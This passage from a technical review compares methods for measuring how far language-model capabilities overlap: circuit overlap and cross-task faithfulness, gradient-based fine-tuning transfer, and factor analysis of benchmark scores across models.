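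They compared circuits in two ways. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in either circuit. Cross-task faithfulness is the share of the model's performance on one task that remains when only the other task's circuit is intact. The median IoU was 0.11, which is low but well above chance, and tasks about form shared hardly more connections with each other (0.15) than with tasks about use (0.11). By cross-task faithfulness, however, the tasks about form clustered together, with medians of 0.11 among tasks about form and 0.14 among tasks about use, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups.

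Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure because it gives more weight to important connections. IoU weights all connections equally and depends heavily on circuit size. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the one for recalling the colours of objects contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their IoU would be only 0.24. Measured overlap also depends on which components are compared. Every circuit included every MLP, so comparing only MLPs would show complete overlap.

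*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares language and arithmetic circuits by the connections they share and by cross-task faithfulness. It divides cross-task faithfulness by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit, much as relative transfer does for probes. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit for sums such as 25 + 3 shared few connections with any of the other circuits, even the one for choosing a year later than a given year.

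Evidence suggests that arithmetic and code capabilities partly overlap. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranked neurons by their importance for the same arithmetic operations in symbols, code and word problems. The three lists overlapped most among the top-ranked neurons and less as the lists grew longer, so the formats seem to share a small set of important neurons. The study tested only arithmetic written as code, not programming in general. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared which activation values differed most between related models. It found incomplete overlap between mathematics, science and code, with more sharing in LLaMA-2 than in Qwen2.5. Because it compared individual values, its result depends on the model's coordinates in a way that a probe's readings don't.

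Circuits also depend on the examples used to find them. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on an equal mixture of two tasks performs both, while a circuit found on either task alone does not perform the other. The mixed circuit may combine two separate mechanisms, just as a joint probe may add up two separate directions.

Circuits and probes can give different measures of overlap because a circuit includes everything needed to get from the prompt to the answer, while a probe reads the state at one point along the way. Two tasks could use the same MLPs to process words and still have perpendicular success directions. It is also possible for two circuits with few shared connections to end in the same signal of confidence.

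### Transfer through fine-tuning

Another approach is to train a model on one task and see how its performance on others changes. *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (Weber, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) did this for 67 grammatical tasks in small models with 27 to 203 million parameters. For each task, it used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and subtracted one sentence's gradient from the other's to isolate the weight changes specific to that task.

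If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B, a small training step on A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$ and changes the loss on B by about

$$-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

The parameter updates of two tasks have a dot product of zero if the tasks change separate parameters, and the tasks then don't affect each other. If they change the same parameters, training on one can help or harm the other, depending on the sign of the dot product. Weber and colleagues found this pattern. In the largest model, transfer between two tasks had a correlation of 0.39 with the overlap between the parameters they changed, and 0.69 with the cosine similarity of their gradients.

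Fine-tuning transfer is the most direct measure of overlap for a developer who plans to train the model further, but it can show more or less overlap than probes do. Training on arithmetic might improve programming scores only by teaching the model to state its answers in the right format, without changing either skill. A probe might also transfer perfectly between two skills that use separate weights, in which case training one would not affect the other.

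### Benchmark scores across models

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying factors that explain why models' scores on many tests rise and fall together. It uses only the scores and doesn't examine the models' internals. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied it to 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and which together explained 82% of the variation. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, so the factors do not always improve together.

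The number of factors depends on the models and tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor that explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. A few models can also strongly influence the factors. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, two versions of InstructGPT scored above 3 on the reasoning factor and no other model scored above 1.04, so part of that factor may describe how those two differ from the rest.

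A factor describes differences between models, while a probe describes differences between inputs to one model. If developers improve arithmetic and programming together by training larger models on more data, the two scores will be highly correlated even if every model uses separate components for the two skills. Conversely, if all models were equally good at arithmetic, their arithmetic scores could not correlate with their programming scores, no matter how many components the two skills shared.

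The same problem affects comparisons between capabilities and safety. Across the 29 models in Burnell and colleagues' data, scores on TruthfulQA, which measures how well a model avoids repeating misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.92 with scores on the maths problems in GSM8K. TruthfulQA also belonged to the reasoning factor. These results don't show that truthfulness and mathematics share a direction in any of the models, or that making one of the models more truthful would change its mathematical ability.
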